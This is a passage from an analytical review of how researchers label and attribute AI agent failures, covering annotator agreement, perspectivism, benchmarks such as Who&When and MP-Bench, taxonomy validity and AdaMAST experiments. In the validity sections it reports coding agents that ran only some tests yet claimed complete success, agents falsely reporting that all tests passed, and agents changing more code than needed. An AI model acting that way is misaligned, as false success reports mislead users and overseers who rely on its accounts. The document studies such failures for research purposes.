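But the main annotator worked with candidate labels suggested by models and keyword searches. An annotator who sees a plausible type suggested from a list of 65 may accept it without considering the rest, particularly when two types fit about equally well. The second person had to search the list without suggestions. Calculating kappa before adjudication, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't remove the influence of the suggestions, because the main annotator saw them before choosing a label.

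This explanation fits the research papers less well, because there the model and the main annotator had a kappa of 0.72 on type, the same as the two people. If suggestions always raised agreement, the model's kappa with the annotator should have been higher here too. Perhaps the annotator relied on the suggestions more for GitHub discussions, which are often untidy, or perhaps the sample of records from 80 papers was too small to show a modest gap. The 150 GitHub failures may also have been harder to label than the full set.

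Comparing the model's labels with the second person's on those 150 failures would help narrow the possible explanations. If their kappa were also about 0.65, the model would have no general advantage, and its close agreement with the main annotator would need explaining. If it were about 0.8, the suggestions would be less likely to explain that agreement. Until someone makes that comparison, 0.65 is the better estimate of how well independent annotators can apply the types.

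### What facets achieve

Facets remove forced choices, such as the one between the three labels for the booking run, but annotators can still disagree on each question. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of these episodes, plus some extra ones for the two questions that apply only to certain cases.

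| Question | Raw agreement |
|---|---|
| What form did the problem take? | 79% |
| What caused it? | 65% |
| How severe was the damage? | 71% |
| Where was the damage? | 76% |
| Was the problem resolved? | 92% |
| Who resolved it? | 85% |

Agreement was lowest on cause. Model annotators also agreed least with one another on cause and severity, and Tang and colleagues conclude that these judgements are intrinsically difficult. That fits the definition of a fault as something a person has to adjudicate. Another possible reason for the low agreement on cause is that annotators could choose several causes and the researchers counted only identical sets as a match, but agreement on form reached 79% under the same rule.

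The gap in agreement between cause and resolution is also smaller than it looks. About 14 of the 100 episodes had a visible resolution, so two people who each marked 14 at random would agree 76% of the time. The observed 92% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.67. For cause, 65% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.59 if all seven causes were equally common and annotators chose one each. Tang and colleagues avoid kappa because some answers are much more common than others, but that imbalance also makes the raw percentages misleading here.

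Facets also make mistakes easier to spot, because some combinations of answers are impossible. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the fault is natural or human-made and whether someone intended harm. Two options for each viewpoint would give 256 combinations, but they consider only 31 likely. A natural fault cannot be malicious, so software could flag that pair of answers as soon as an annotator enters it. With a single list of categories, the same mistake would look like any other disagreement between annotators.

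The extra questions take time, so a team should first check that they address the problem. It can take failures that two annotators labeled differently using its existing list and ask each annotator whether the other's label is also true. If both usually say yes, the list makes them choose between compatible labels, and separate questions should help. If they say no, splitting the list will only move the disagreement into one of the new questions.

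## When both annotators may be right

Some disagreements remain after a team has clarified its definitions, added missing evidence and put separate questions into separate facets. In the failed room booking, the people who maintain the agent and those who maintain the booking service could agree on every fact and still blame different things. Under perspectivism, an approach in machine learning, such disagreement can be informative, and teams should not always reduce it to one label. This approach is difficult to apply to agent failures because a defensible second opinion and a careless mistake look the same in a table of labels.

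### From one true label to human label variation

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reject the assumption that every item has one correct label. They claim that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and has most to do with agreement. They have many people label the same sentence and treat the spread of labels as a record of the reasonable ways to interpret it.

The claim that truth is only consensus goes too far for agent traces. Whether a tool call lacked a required field is a matter of fact, and a mistake that every annotator made would still be a mistake. But some items can have more than one defensible label even if facts are not relative.

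The usual term for differences between plausible labels is "human label variation", from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). "Variation" leaves room for several plausible labels, while "disagreement" can imply that at least one person is wrong, as *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) explains. Plank argues that this variation affects data, training and evaluation. For example, if a benchmark accepts only one answer per item, a model that gives another plausible label is marked wrong.

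In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained models to predict each annotator's labels separately. They used social media posts in which 18 annotators had marked hate speech and 82 others had marked emotions. Their model has a shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator, trained only on the posts that person labelled. A majority vote of these outputs matched or beat a model trained directly on majority labels in all seven tasks.

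Majority labels can be inconsistent when different people label different posts. Two posts with the same insulting phrase may get opposite labels because different groups voted on them. A model with a separate output for each annotator preserves each person's consistency. The spread of these outputs' predictions also tracked disagreement among annotators better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty, so a system could use it to decide which posts to send to a person.

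A failure-labelling tool could likewise predict how the agent's maintainers and the service's maintainers would each label a run, but it would probably need far more data than most teams have. The hate speech annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, and a post takes much less time to read than a trace.

Researchers now distinguish weak perspectivism, which keeps every annotator's labels in the data, from strong perspectivism, which also represents their different views in a model's output. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys more than 110 works and traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition of a shared task in which research teams build models that learn from disagreement.

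Most of this work concerns clearly subjective matters. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) notes that people also disagree on tasks usually considered objective, and suggests that properties of the task may be responsible. Labelling failures is closer to these tasks than to labelling hate speech, so annotators' disagreements about failures need not reflect their values or backgrounds.

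### Label distributions

A team can preserve annotators' disagreement by recording the share who chose each label, called a label distribution. If six of ten annotators label the booking run "repetition", three choose "external tool fault" and one chooses "invalid tool call", the distribution is 60%, 30% and 10%. A model can train on these shares, and an evaluator can check how closely the model's predicted probabilities match them.

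Estimating the distribution of labels reliably takes many annotators. Suppose qualified people would split evenly between two labels. Three of them would all agree a quarter of the time, and even 100 would estimate the split with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. At the speed of Barke and colleagues' annotators, 100 labels for a single trace would take more than 30 hours.

A distribution also counts mistakes as opinions. "Invalid tool call" is wrong for the booking run, but the distribution gives it a 10% share. Adding annotators would make the estimate of that share more precise but wouldn't show that the label was a mistake.

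### Asking for reasons and reviewing them

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to separate mistakes from defensible variation. Annotators judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers chose 500 pairs from a collection already known for disagreement.

In the first round, four annotators worked independently. They could give a pair more than one label, but had to explain each label in one sentence. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if no annotator who gave it still endorses their own explanation.

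In the first sentence of one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. In the second, they can cost as much as $5. One annotator wrote that the second follows from the first, but all four annotators later rejected that explanation. Another chose "contradiction" because the price in the text was in cents, not dollars. That annotator later withdrew the label, although two colleagues accepted the explanation. The withdrawal seems right, because a maximum price can't be inferred from a minimum. Approval from colleagues therefore doesn't prove that a label is defensible.

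| Labels kept | Different labels per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those with an explanation its author still endorsed | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those with an explanation most of the other annotators endorsed | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that annotators found errors in 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) they had labeled. This count seems to include every pair with a withdrawn explanation, because only 129 of the 878 labels (about 15%) lost the support of everyone who had chosen them. If only those labels count as errors, at most 129 pairs were affected.

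The final rise in alpha is partly automatic, because removing labels that other annotators reject removes disagreement. The rise from 0.35 to 0.50 is better evidence that some of the original disagreement was error. But annotators saw everyone's explanations before judging their own, and some may have withdrawn a sound but unpopular label.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses these judgements and divides variation among labels into four sources: the difficulty of the item, an annotator's lasting tendencies, momentary lapses and differences in interpretation. Some annotators were stricter than others, so whether an explanation was approved depended slightly more on who judged it than on the sentence pair. It hardly depended on who had written the explanation.

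Chew and colleagues also found that some annotators approved particular annotators' explanations more often than strictness alone would predict. They take this as a sign of shared interpretations, but caution that two people might also share a bad shortcut or the same training. Annotators may also have favoured their own explanations, which they judged in four of the 16 author-and-judge combinations. Repeating the analysis without those four would test this.

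A second round of labelling is less informative without the annotators' reasons. In *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (Wu, 2026), two annotators labelled 300 Chinese text excerpts for 14 features, then relabelled the cases on which they had disagreed. Five features were reliable in the first round, four more became reliable in the second, and the other five remained unreliable. Wu concludes that the annotation scheme doesn't define those five precisely enough. That is plausible, but annotators would also keep disagreeing if both of their interpretations were defensible.

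Written reasons can also show that annotators disagree even when they choose the same label. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts the VariErr explanations by type of reasoning to study how annotators differ in their reasoning as well as their labels. Two people might both label the booking run "repetition", one because the extra calls wasted time and the other because the agent ignored an error message. They would probably want different repairs.

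### What makes an error decisive

Perspectivism challenges failure attribution most directly, because most benchmarks for that task assume every failed run has one responsible step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake in a failed run a decisive error if correcting it would have made the run succeed. In the corrected run, earlier steps stay the same and later ones change as needed "to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

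Suppose an agent has to report the combined price of a train ticket and a hotel room. It misreads the ticket price at step 3 and the room price at step 7, so its total is wrong. Whether either mistake is decisive depends on what happens after the correction:

| After the correction | Correct only step 3 | Correct only step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps stay exactly as they were | Fails, because the room price is still wrong | Fails, because the ticket price is still wrong |
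| All later steps go right | Succeeds | Succeeds if the agent can recheck the ticket price |
| The agent runs again from that point | Succeeds if it reads the room price correctly this time | Succeeds if it happens to recheck the ticket price |

If the later steps stay the same after a correction, neither mistake is decisive alone, although together they explain the failure. If all later steps are assumed to go right, as in Who&When, both mistakes can be decisive, and the earliest-mistake rule selects step 3. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows Who&When but defines the corrected run as the system executing again from the corrected step, so the mistake identified as decisive may change from one attempt to the next.

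The Who&When definition can also select a harmless mistake. Suppose the agent had misread the travel date at step 1 and corrected itself at step 2. If step 1 and everything after it had been right, the run would have succeeded. Step 1 is therefore the earliest step that meets the definition, even though the mistake had no effect on the total. An annotator would presumably ignore it, but the formula has no condition that excludes it.

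Unlike the definition, the instructions tell annotators to choose the agent that made the "most serious mistake" when several agents made mistakes, and to allow some subjectivity. An annotator who follows the definition would choose an early minor mistake over a more serious one that another agent made later. An annotator who follows the instructions might choose the later mistake, and their disagreement would be a fault in the scheme.

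Three experts divided the failures among themselves, and each marked the labels they were unsure about, between 15% and 30% of their total. They discussed those cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. Because only one expert initially labeled each failure, the study gives no rate of agreement between independent annotators across the whole dataset.

Some of the uncertainty probably came from the logs, which record what each agent produced but leave out much of what it had been shown. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. When its researchers reran one of the systems to recover the missing inputs, most of the ambiguity in their example disappeared.

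### Three experts and 289 traces

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible attributions. It supports this with MP-Bench, a set of 289 traces from multi-agent systems. Three experts with at least five years' experience in AI read every trace independently. For each step, they recorded whether it was a failure and, if so, why and what the agent should have done instead. Each expert spent about 115 hours on this.

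Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, exactly two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. So about 35% of an average expert's flags were on steps that neither of the others flagged, and the F1 score between pairs of experts was about 0.48.

According to In and colleagues, experts differ because they consider different strategies correct. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to start by searching the web, while another accepts starting with code. If the agents go straight to code, the first analyst would flag that step, and the second would look for a later mistake. Each attribution follows from a reasonable view of how to do the task.

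This could well happen, but the experts' instructions allow other explanations. The experts had to mark each action as correct or incorrect, but not whether an incorrect action had caused the failure. Their flags therefore show disagreement about which actions were mistakes. A trace with five mistakes can still have a single decisive one, so the percentages don't directly contradict Who&When.

The guide also doesn't specify how bad an action must be to count as incorrect, so one expert may flag a slow but successful search while another may not. Experts also had to mark every occurrence of a repeated failure, so a single difference of opinion about the booking run could add five flags to the 56.1%. Missing evidence may also have contributed to the disagreement, since the fields described in the guide include each agent's actions but not the inputs behind them.

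### Scoring a ranking instead of one answer

MP-Bench ranks the flagged steps by how many experts chose them. To test a model, In and colleagues ran it three times on each trace and ranked the steps by how many runs flagged them. They compared the two rankings using nDCG, a measure that gives more credit for placing the most widely flagged steps near the top.

Suppose three experts flagged step 4 and one flagged step 9, but the model ranks step 9 first and step 4 second. In the simplest version of nDCG, each step adds its number of votes divided by log₂(position + 1). The model's ranking totals 1/1 + 3/1.58, or 2.89, and the ideal order totals 3/1 + 1/1.58, or 3.63. The score is 2.89 / 3.63, or 0.80. A benchmark that accepted only step 4 as the top answer would give the model a zero.

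The version that In and colleagues mainly use gives still more weight to widely flagged steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on it for traces from a hand-built system, which averaged 33 steps, and 0.79 for shorter traces from automatically built systems. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31, respectively. By contrast, the best method in the original Who&When tests found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they were because they accepted only one answer.

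The two sets of results are hard to compare because an nDCG of 0.44 doesn't mean that a model is right 44% of the time, and because MP-Bench used several newer models. A fairer test would score the same model outputs on the same traces twice, once against the full ranking and once against a single answer per trace.

The ranking also loses part of the experts' perspectives. If the web-first analyst flags step 2 and the code-first analyst flags step 6, each step gets one vote. The ranking doesn't record that the flags are based on different plans, so a developer who repaired both steps might end up with conflicting instructions. When several experts flag the same step, a language model merges their reasons into one explanation, which can hide more of their differences.

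In and colleagues recommend giving lower priority to steps with fewer votes. This makes sense if a flag from only one expert reflects personal preference, but not if that expert noticed a real error the others missed.

### Could the experts simply have missed errors?

Suppose every flagged step is a real error, and each expert independently notices any given error with the same probability p. Then:

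- all three notice an error with probability p³;
- exactly two notice it with probability 3p²(1 − p);
- exactly one notices it with probability 3p(1 − p)².

Under this simple model, the ratio of "three" to "two" should be p / (3(1 − p)). In MP-Bench it is 16.2 / 27.8, or 0.58, so p would be about 0.64. The ratio of "two" to "one" should be p / (1 − p). It is 27.8 / 56.1, or 0.50, so p would be about 0.33. The model has only one p, so it doesn't fit the data.

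The explanation still fails if some experts are more attentive than others. If each expert had their own fixed probability of flagging, the share for "three" multiplied by the share for "one" could be at most a third of the square of the share for "two", which is 0.026. In MP-Bench the product is 0.091, so there are too many unanimous and lone flags relative to the number of flags by exactly two experts.

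A slightly more realistic model fits well. It assumes that 21% of errors are obvious and the rest are subtle. Each expert has a 75% chance of noticing an obvious error and a 20% chance of noticing a subtle one.

| Experts who flagged the step | MP-Bench | Best fit with one probability (0.44) | Obvious and subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 10.4% | 16.0% |
| Two | 27.8% | 39.5% | 27.8% |
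| One | 56.1% | 50.1% | 56.2% |

In this model, the three experts agree on the correct strategy. Every lone flag is a real error that the other two overlooked, and all three would have missed about 41% of the errors in the traces. If that were true, giving lone flags low priority would be a bad policy.

False alarms could also explain the figures. Of every 100 flagged steps, 56 were flagged by only one expert. If each expert notices real errors 64% of the time, real errors would account for all the steps with two or three flags but only about 16 of those 56. The other 40 would be mistakes by a single expert. A quarter of all the experts' flags would then be false alarms, which is high for screened professionals but possible when traces are long and the threshold for flagging is vague.

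Different strategies would also fit the three shares, as would a combination of all three explanations. Because the shares add up to 100%, only two of them are independent, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

When In and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 repeatedly on the same trace, it flagged different steps. They see this as further evidence that failures have several plausible attributions. But the runs used the same model and the same instructions, so random variation is at least as good an explanation. Later in the paper, they describe differences between repeated runs as mainly random and differences between models as more meaningful. Scores for most models also rose as the number of runs increased from three to ten, as we would expect if averaging reduced random errors.

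### What the written reasons can settle

The experts' reasons are better evidence than their votes. If an expert flagged a step because the agent had read the opening hours of the wrong branch, anyone can check the page. If the expert flagged it because the agent should have searched the web before writing code, the flag depends on a view about strategy. Someone could sort a sample of the flags raised by only one expert this way without recruiting new annotators. With 100 flags, the estimated share that depended on strategy would have a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points.

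Experts wrote reasons only for the steps they flagged. When an expert left a step alone, they may have approved of it, thought the mistake too minor to flag, or not read it carefully. A review like VariErr's would fill this gap. After a few weeks, each expert would see all three experts' flags and reasons, without names or vote counts, and say whether each reason is sound and whether they would flag the step now.

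VariErr asked only whether an explanation made sense. The second question matters because an expert might accept a colleague's reasoning without sharing the conclusion.

| Would the original expert still flag the step? | Do the others find the reason sound? | Would the others now flag it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | False alarm, or an expert who changed their mind |
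| Yes | Yes | Yes | The others had overlooked the error |
| Yes | Yes | No | Perspective difference, or an unclear threshold |
| Yes | No | No | A factual dispute that someone needs to check |

The team could separate the two explanations in the third row by defining the threshold and asking again. Experts who had only drawn the line in different places should then agree, and any remaining disagreement should come from preferring different strategies. MP-Bench includes the reasons needed for such a review, but In and colleagues do not report one. Their figures show that experts working independently flag different steps, but not how often more than one of them is right.

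### The case for choosing one step by rule

Many researchers prefer a convention that selects one step per run. *DCFA* (2026) argues that the earliest decisive error is the most useful place to start a repair. A developer with a hundred failed runs can't follow up every mistake in every trace, and training or testing an attribution model is easier with one answer for each run.

Annotators can also apply a shared rule fairly consistently, as SymFail's 73.9% three-way agreement on the step and the results from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and Atla suggest.

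These results show that much of the disagreement in MP-Bench may be avoidable, but they don't refute perspectivism. Annotators can follow a shared rule while believing that another answer is equally good, just as drivers can keep to the left without thinking it's the correct side. Their level of agreement under a rule is therefore weak evidence of how many steps they would consider defensible without one.

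Researchers also use different conventions for choosing the step that caused a failure. Suppose one agent misreads a ticket price at step 3. At step 5, a price-checking agent approves the wrong price, and the system reports it. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. Who&When's definition selects step 3 because it came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* selects step 5 because the system could still have recovered until the checker approved the price. In *DeFA* (2026), a language model would choose between the steps by comparing how directly each mistake explains the failure and how well the evidence supports it.

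All three rules are reasonable, but two teams using different rules could each reach perfect agreement among their annotators and still send developers to different parts of the system. A team should choose its rule based on what it can repair. If misread prices are common and hard to prevent, the team should work on the checker. Improving the reading makes more sense when the checker catches nearly everything.

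If annotators label only the earliest faulty step, the labels leave out the checker's failure. Over many runs, a developer would see many misread prices and no failed checks, and might never repair the checker. Jin and colleagues note that their root-cause step is unique "by definition" and that the remaining steps may also contain errors. Someone who sees only the finished labels could easily assume those steps were correct.

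Joint causes are harder to handle with any rule that picks a single step. In the example of the ticket and the hotel room, repairing either misreading alone leaves the total wrong, so a developer who tests one repair at a time may conclude that neither helps. Existing tests that re-run steps have the same limitation. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* includes a method that replays individual steps with changes but doesn't try combinations of changes. It raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

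A team could run the agent several times under each of four conditions: no correction, only the ticket price corrected, only the room price corrected, and both corrected. If the agent usually succeeds only when both are corrected, the label should name both steps. If either correction is enough, as with the price checker, the team can use its convention to choose a primary step for counting and keep the other as an alternative. A long trace has too many pairs of steps to test them all, but the team can test just the steps that annotators flagged, using their descriptions of what the agent should have done as the corrections.

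## Whether agreement shows that the categories are good

A team could sort its failed runs by trace length: under 20 steps, 20 to 50, and over 50. A program could count the steps, so every annotator would give the same label and kappa would be 1. But the labels wouldn't help anyone decide what to repair, because a long trace may contain a repeated booking call, a misread price or a service outage.

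Sorting traces by length is perfectly reliable, since repeating it gives the same result, but it has almost no validity, because the categories don't capture what the team wants to know. They resemble the arbitrary classes described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, such as "round and green things", which correspond only to the property used to pick them out. If long traces contained more loops, the length label would be somewhat informative, but labeling the loops directly would be better.

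### How reliability limits validity

Suppose each failure has one correct label and two annotators agree on 70% of failures. At least one of them is wrong about each of the other 30%, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. In general, average accuracy is at most (1 + raw agreement) / 2. Agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two annotators can make the same mistake every time. In SymFail, the adjudicator removed 16 labels that all three annotators had chosen.

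The ceiling applies to the labels, not to the distinction behind them. The distinction between "expired credentials" and "rate limit reached" is valid even if annotators have to guess which one applies. The ceiling also doesn't hold when a failure has several defensible labels, because annotators can then disagree without any of them being wrong.

Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that high agreement doesn't make labels correct. They still aimed for it because they felt that outsiders would otherwise not accept their labels as valid. Harvey and colleagues describe several checks on validity itself, most of which suit failure categories:

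- Content validity: whether the categories cover the whole concept. MAST's lack of a category for faults in external tools is a weakness here.
- Convergent validity: whether the labels fit other sound measurements of related things, such as developers' records of what they repaired.
- Discriminant validity: whether the labels are free of things they shouldn't capture. If someone can predict the failure category from the annotator's name, the labels partly record the annotator's habits.
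- Predictive validity: whether the labels predict something that annotators didn't use to assign them.

Data in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* allow a rough check of how well categories predict failure. A model labelled 150 runs of a coding agent, which had failed to solve its task in 34% of them. Of the 12 runs in which the agent had changed more code than it needed to, 11 had failed. Of the 61 in which it had run only some of the tests and reported complete success, 41% had failed, not much more than the overall rate. The first category predicts failure far better than the second, although 12 runs is a small sample. The second may still matter to a user who was told that all the tests had passed.

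### Real kinds and useful tools

On one view, failures fall into real kinds, and a good taxonomy should find the boundaries between them. This is often called "carving nature at its joints", a metaphor that goes back to Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. Zinc is a natural kind, but "cars manufactured in Germany" is not.

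The clearest examples of natural kinds are the chemical elements. Chlorine has 17 protons, argon has 18, and no atom falls between them. Agent failures don't have such clean gaps, since an agent can repeat a call twice, five times or fifty times. The philosopher Richard Boyd offered a looser model of kinds, with biological species as his main example. In his model, members of a kind share a cluster of properties that some mechanism usually keeps together, but a member may lack any one of them.

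The same model can apply to illness. According to de Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, a disease's underlying process explains why its symptoms, likely course and response to treatment go together. A real kind of agent failure would similarly have a mechanism that explains both what the traces look like and which repairs work.

Failures that look alike may have different mechanisms. People long treated jade as one mineral, but the name covers two. "Repetition" could be a similar category. One agent might repeat a call because the error message is uninformative, and another because the earlier result is no longer in its context. The traces may look nearly identical, but the first agent needs a better error message and the second needs better memory.

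Looking for mechanisms still involves human choices. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention helps decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one ends and another begins. In the failed room booking, the mechanism could be the model's tendency to repeat earlier actions, the tool's uninformative reply, or the missing retry limit. All three may have contributed, but the model's developer, the tool's maintainer and the agent's maintainer would probably each choose the one they could change.

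On the other view, categories are tools to be judged by how well they serve a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a moderate version, John Dupré's "promiscuous realism". Dupré thinks the world contains many real similarities and that people can legitimately classify by different ones. Florists count calla lilies as lilies even though botanists don't place them in the genus *Lilium*, and neither classification is wrong.

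A repair team and an auditor could disagree about categories in the same way. Suppose two agents falsely report that all tests passed, one because the test log was cut short and the other because its instructions told it never to mention problems. The repair team should separate these failures, because the first agent needs a longer log and the second needs new instructions. An auditor who wants to know how often users receive false reports can group them together, but may need to separate a false report about a hobby project from one about hospital software.

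The moderate version is more convincing than either extreme. Developers' purpose doesn't affect whether a longer log stops the false reports, but it determines whether that fact should define a category. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* presents a method, AdaMAST, that fits this view. AdaMAST derives categories from a system's own traces, and its three main groups depend on where the repair would go: the software around the agents, an agent's role, or the agent's knowledge of the task. The paper denies that there is a hidden true taxonomy for the method to recover.

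### What happened in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about the validity of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, which classifies disorders by explicit criteria. In its current form, which dates from 1980, clinicians check whether a patient has met a certain number of criteria for a certain time. *The third wave of biological psychiatry* explains that the fourth edition describes disorders in terms that different clinicians can apply reliably, without assuming what causes them. Stein, Phillips and colleagues (2010) note in *What is a Mental/Psychiatric Disorder?* that the third and fourth editions were praised for their rigorous and reliable criteria but also criticized.

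One criticism is that clinicians can agree on a diagnosis that mixes several conditions. *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* quotes Jerome Wakefield, who argues that most DSM categories are syndromes covering many different causes. The agent failure category "Repetition" may also cover many different causes.

The criticism applies to some diagnoses more than others. *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, in Psychiatric Times, reports that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are among the few with fairly consistent findings on course, outcome and genetics. Tsou (2016) argues in *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM* that schizophrenia and depression are natural kinds with stable biological mechanisms. A single verdict on a whole taxonomy can therefore hide differences between its categories, as a single kappa can.

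Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011) argue in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* that disorders don't each have one defining essence, because they have many causes and fuzzy boundaries. They prefer a version of Boyd's model in which shared causal mechanisms define the kind, as *The autism puzzle* explains.

Experts told the committee planning the DSM's future that the manual favours reliability over validity, according to *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026). Some scientists also blame badly drawn boundaries between diagnoses for the slow search for biological markers, since a marker is hard to find if the patients in a study have different conditions. Oquendo and colleagues call the concern valid but conclude that no alternative is ready and that clinicians need a workable classification in the meantime. The American Psychiatric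 Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes proposals to add biological factors, life circumstances and daily functioning to diagnosis. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (May 2026) objects that the plans still largely overlook validity.

Rett syndrome shows how a better account of causes can make a classification worse for some users. The manual's editors removed the syndrome after researchers found its genetic basis. Oquendo and colleagues report that some American insurers then stopped paying for treatment of its psychiatric symptoms. Patients still had those symptoms, and the old category had been useful for treating them.

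Reliable criteria were still worth having, because researchers in different hospitals can't compare results if they mean different things by the same diagnosis. But researchers may then keep looking for the causes of diagnoses that clinicians defined partly for ease of use. A team working on agents could make the same mistake by looking for a single cause of repetition.

### Do better categories make better agents?

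AdaMAST's developers acknowledge that their agreement check measures whether annotators apply the categories consistently, not whether the categories are correct. A list of categories based on trace length could pass the check. The developers therefore also tested whether the categories helped agents.

In one test, two coding agents, Claude Code and SWE-agent, worked on 50 software repair tasks. Claude Code attempted each task three times and SWE-agent once. At set points, the agents paused, checked their recent steps against a list of failures and fixed any they found.

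| What the agent received | Claude Code, tasks solved | SWE-agent, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 64.0% | 50% |
| Prompts to reflect in its own words | Not tested | 60% |
| MAST's fixed list | 67.3% | 68% |
| AdaMAST's induced list | 70.7% | 70% |

The two lists differ by five solved runs out of 150 for Claude Code and one out of 50 for SWE-agent. If the Claude Code runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −7 to 14 percentage points. Both lists were tested on the same tasks, which should narrow the interval. But at least 22 of the 50 tasks were solved every time, with or without a list, and at least five were never solved, so at most 23 could show a difference between the lists. Reliably detecting a true difference as large as the one for Claude Code would take about 3,000 independent runs per list.

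Even a clear win would not show that AdaMAST draws better boundaries between categories. Its list for Claude Code has 32 categories, compared with MAST's 14, and came from runs on the same family of tasks. Some categories describe problems typical of the software being repaired, so the list may have worked as a set of hints. In a separate experiment that supports this possibility, a program repeatedly rewrote an agent that solved mathematics problems, using feedback in one of three forms. The agents averaged 56.7% with failures coded by category, 61.1% with a prose summary of the same findings and 56.7% with raw excerpts. Three runs of each form are too few to rank them, but the results give no sign that sorting the feedback into categories helped.

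The largest comparison also used this kind of rewriting. On 655 olympiad problems, the agent developed with AdaMAST's list solved 91.9% and the one developed with MAST's solved 89.5%, a difference of 16 problems. The researchers ran only one search with each list. When they repeated searches on a smaller benchmark with the same kind of feedback, the results had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

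AdaMAST's lead is a little larger in a test of trajectory selection, where a program picks the best of five recorded attempts at a task without knowing which succeeded. The program scores each attempt against criteria derived from a failure list and uses general features, such as the number of error messages. The researchers also tried failure lists from unrelated kinds of work. The table covers attempts by Claude Code and another agent program, terminus-2.

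| Failure list behind the criteria | terminus-2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| None, average attempt | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| MAST | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| AdaMAST, from the same benchmark | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| AdaMAST, from competitive programming | 73.0% | 70.1% |
| AdaMAST, from olympiad problems | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| AdaMAST, from science and mathematics questions | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| Perfect selection | 77.5% | 80.5% |

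AdaMAST's matched list beat MAST by about four tasks for terminus-2 and three for Claude Code. For a third program, ForgeCode, it led by one task, 89.9% to 88.8%, and could not have done better, since perfect selection would also give 89.9%.

The matched list did no better than the olympiad list, which describes mistakes such as counting combinations wrongly. The matched list's advantage over MAST therefore can't come from fitting the tasks. Cutting it from 44 categories to five also left the terminus-2 result at 73.0%. The paper concludes that the selection program and its general features account for much of the result. The test is good evidence that signs of failure help to choose between attempts, but it provides little evidence about which taxonomy is better.

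### Does every kind of agent need its own taxonomy?

AdaMAST's lists for six domains had little in common. The paper measures this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of categories two lists share divided by the number of distinct categories in the two combined. The average was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 categories would score if they shared five.

The paper takes this as evidence that no fixed checklist is enough. The evidence is reasonable against using one short list everywhere, and it fits Li and colleagues' finding that many GitHub failures have no counterpart in MAST. It is much weaker against a large universal taxonomy in which each system uses only some of the categories. Doctors in children's and geriatric wards treat different illnesses, for example, but can use the same classification of diseases.

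The lists also differ in length, which lowers the index. The list for command-line tasks has 44 categories and the one for theorem problems has 13. Even if all 13 appeared among the 44, the index would be only 0.30. With the list sizes in the paper, the highest possible average across all pairs is about 0.64.

Overlap also depends on how the lists name failures and how detailed their categories are. The theorem list includes "Premature_Reasoning_Truncation", for a solver that stops partway through a derivation. The command-line list leads to a criterion called "Premature_Termination", for an agent that stops before finishing its task. Someone could count these as one failure or two. When the researchers translated every list into a fixed set of broad families, such as looping and running out of context, average overlap rose to 0.50. Some of that rise is automatic, because broader families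 make two lists more likely to match, and if there were only one family, the index would be 1.

Neither figure shows how many categories the domains really share. Running AdaMAST twice on different traces from the same system would give a baseline. If the two resulting lists of categories overlapped by only 0.2, most of the difference between domains would come from the procedure, whereas an overlap of 0.6 would mean that much more of it came from the domains. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

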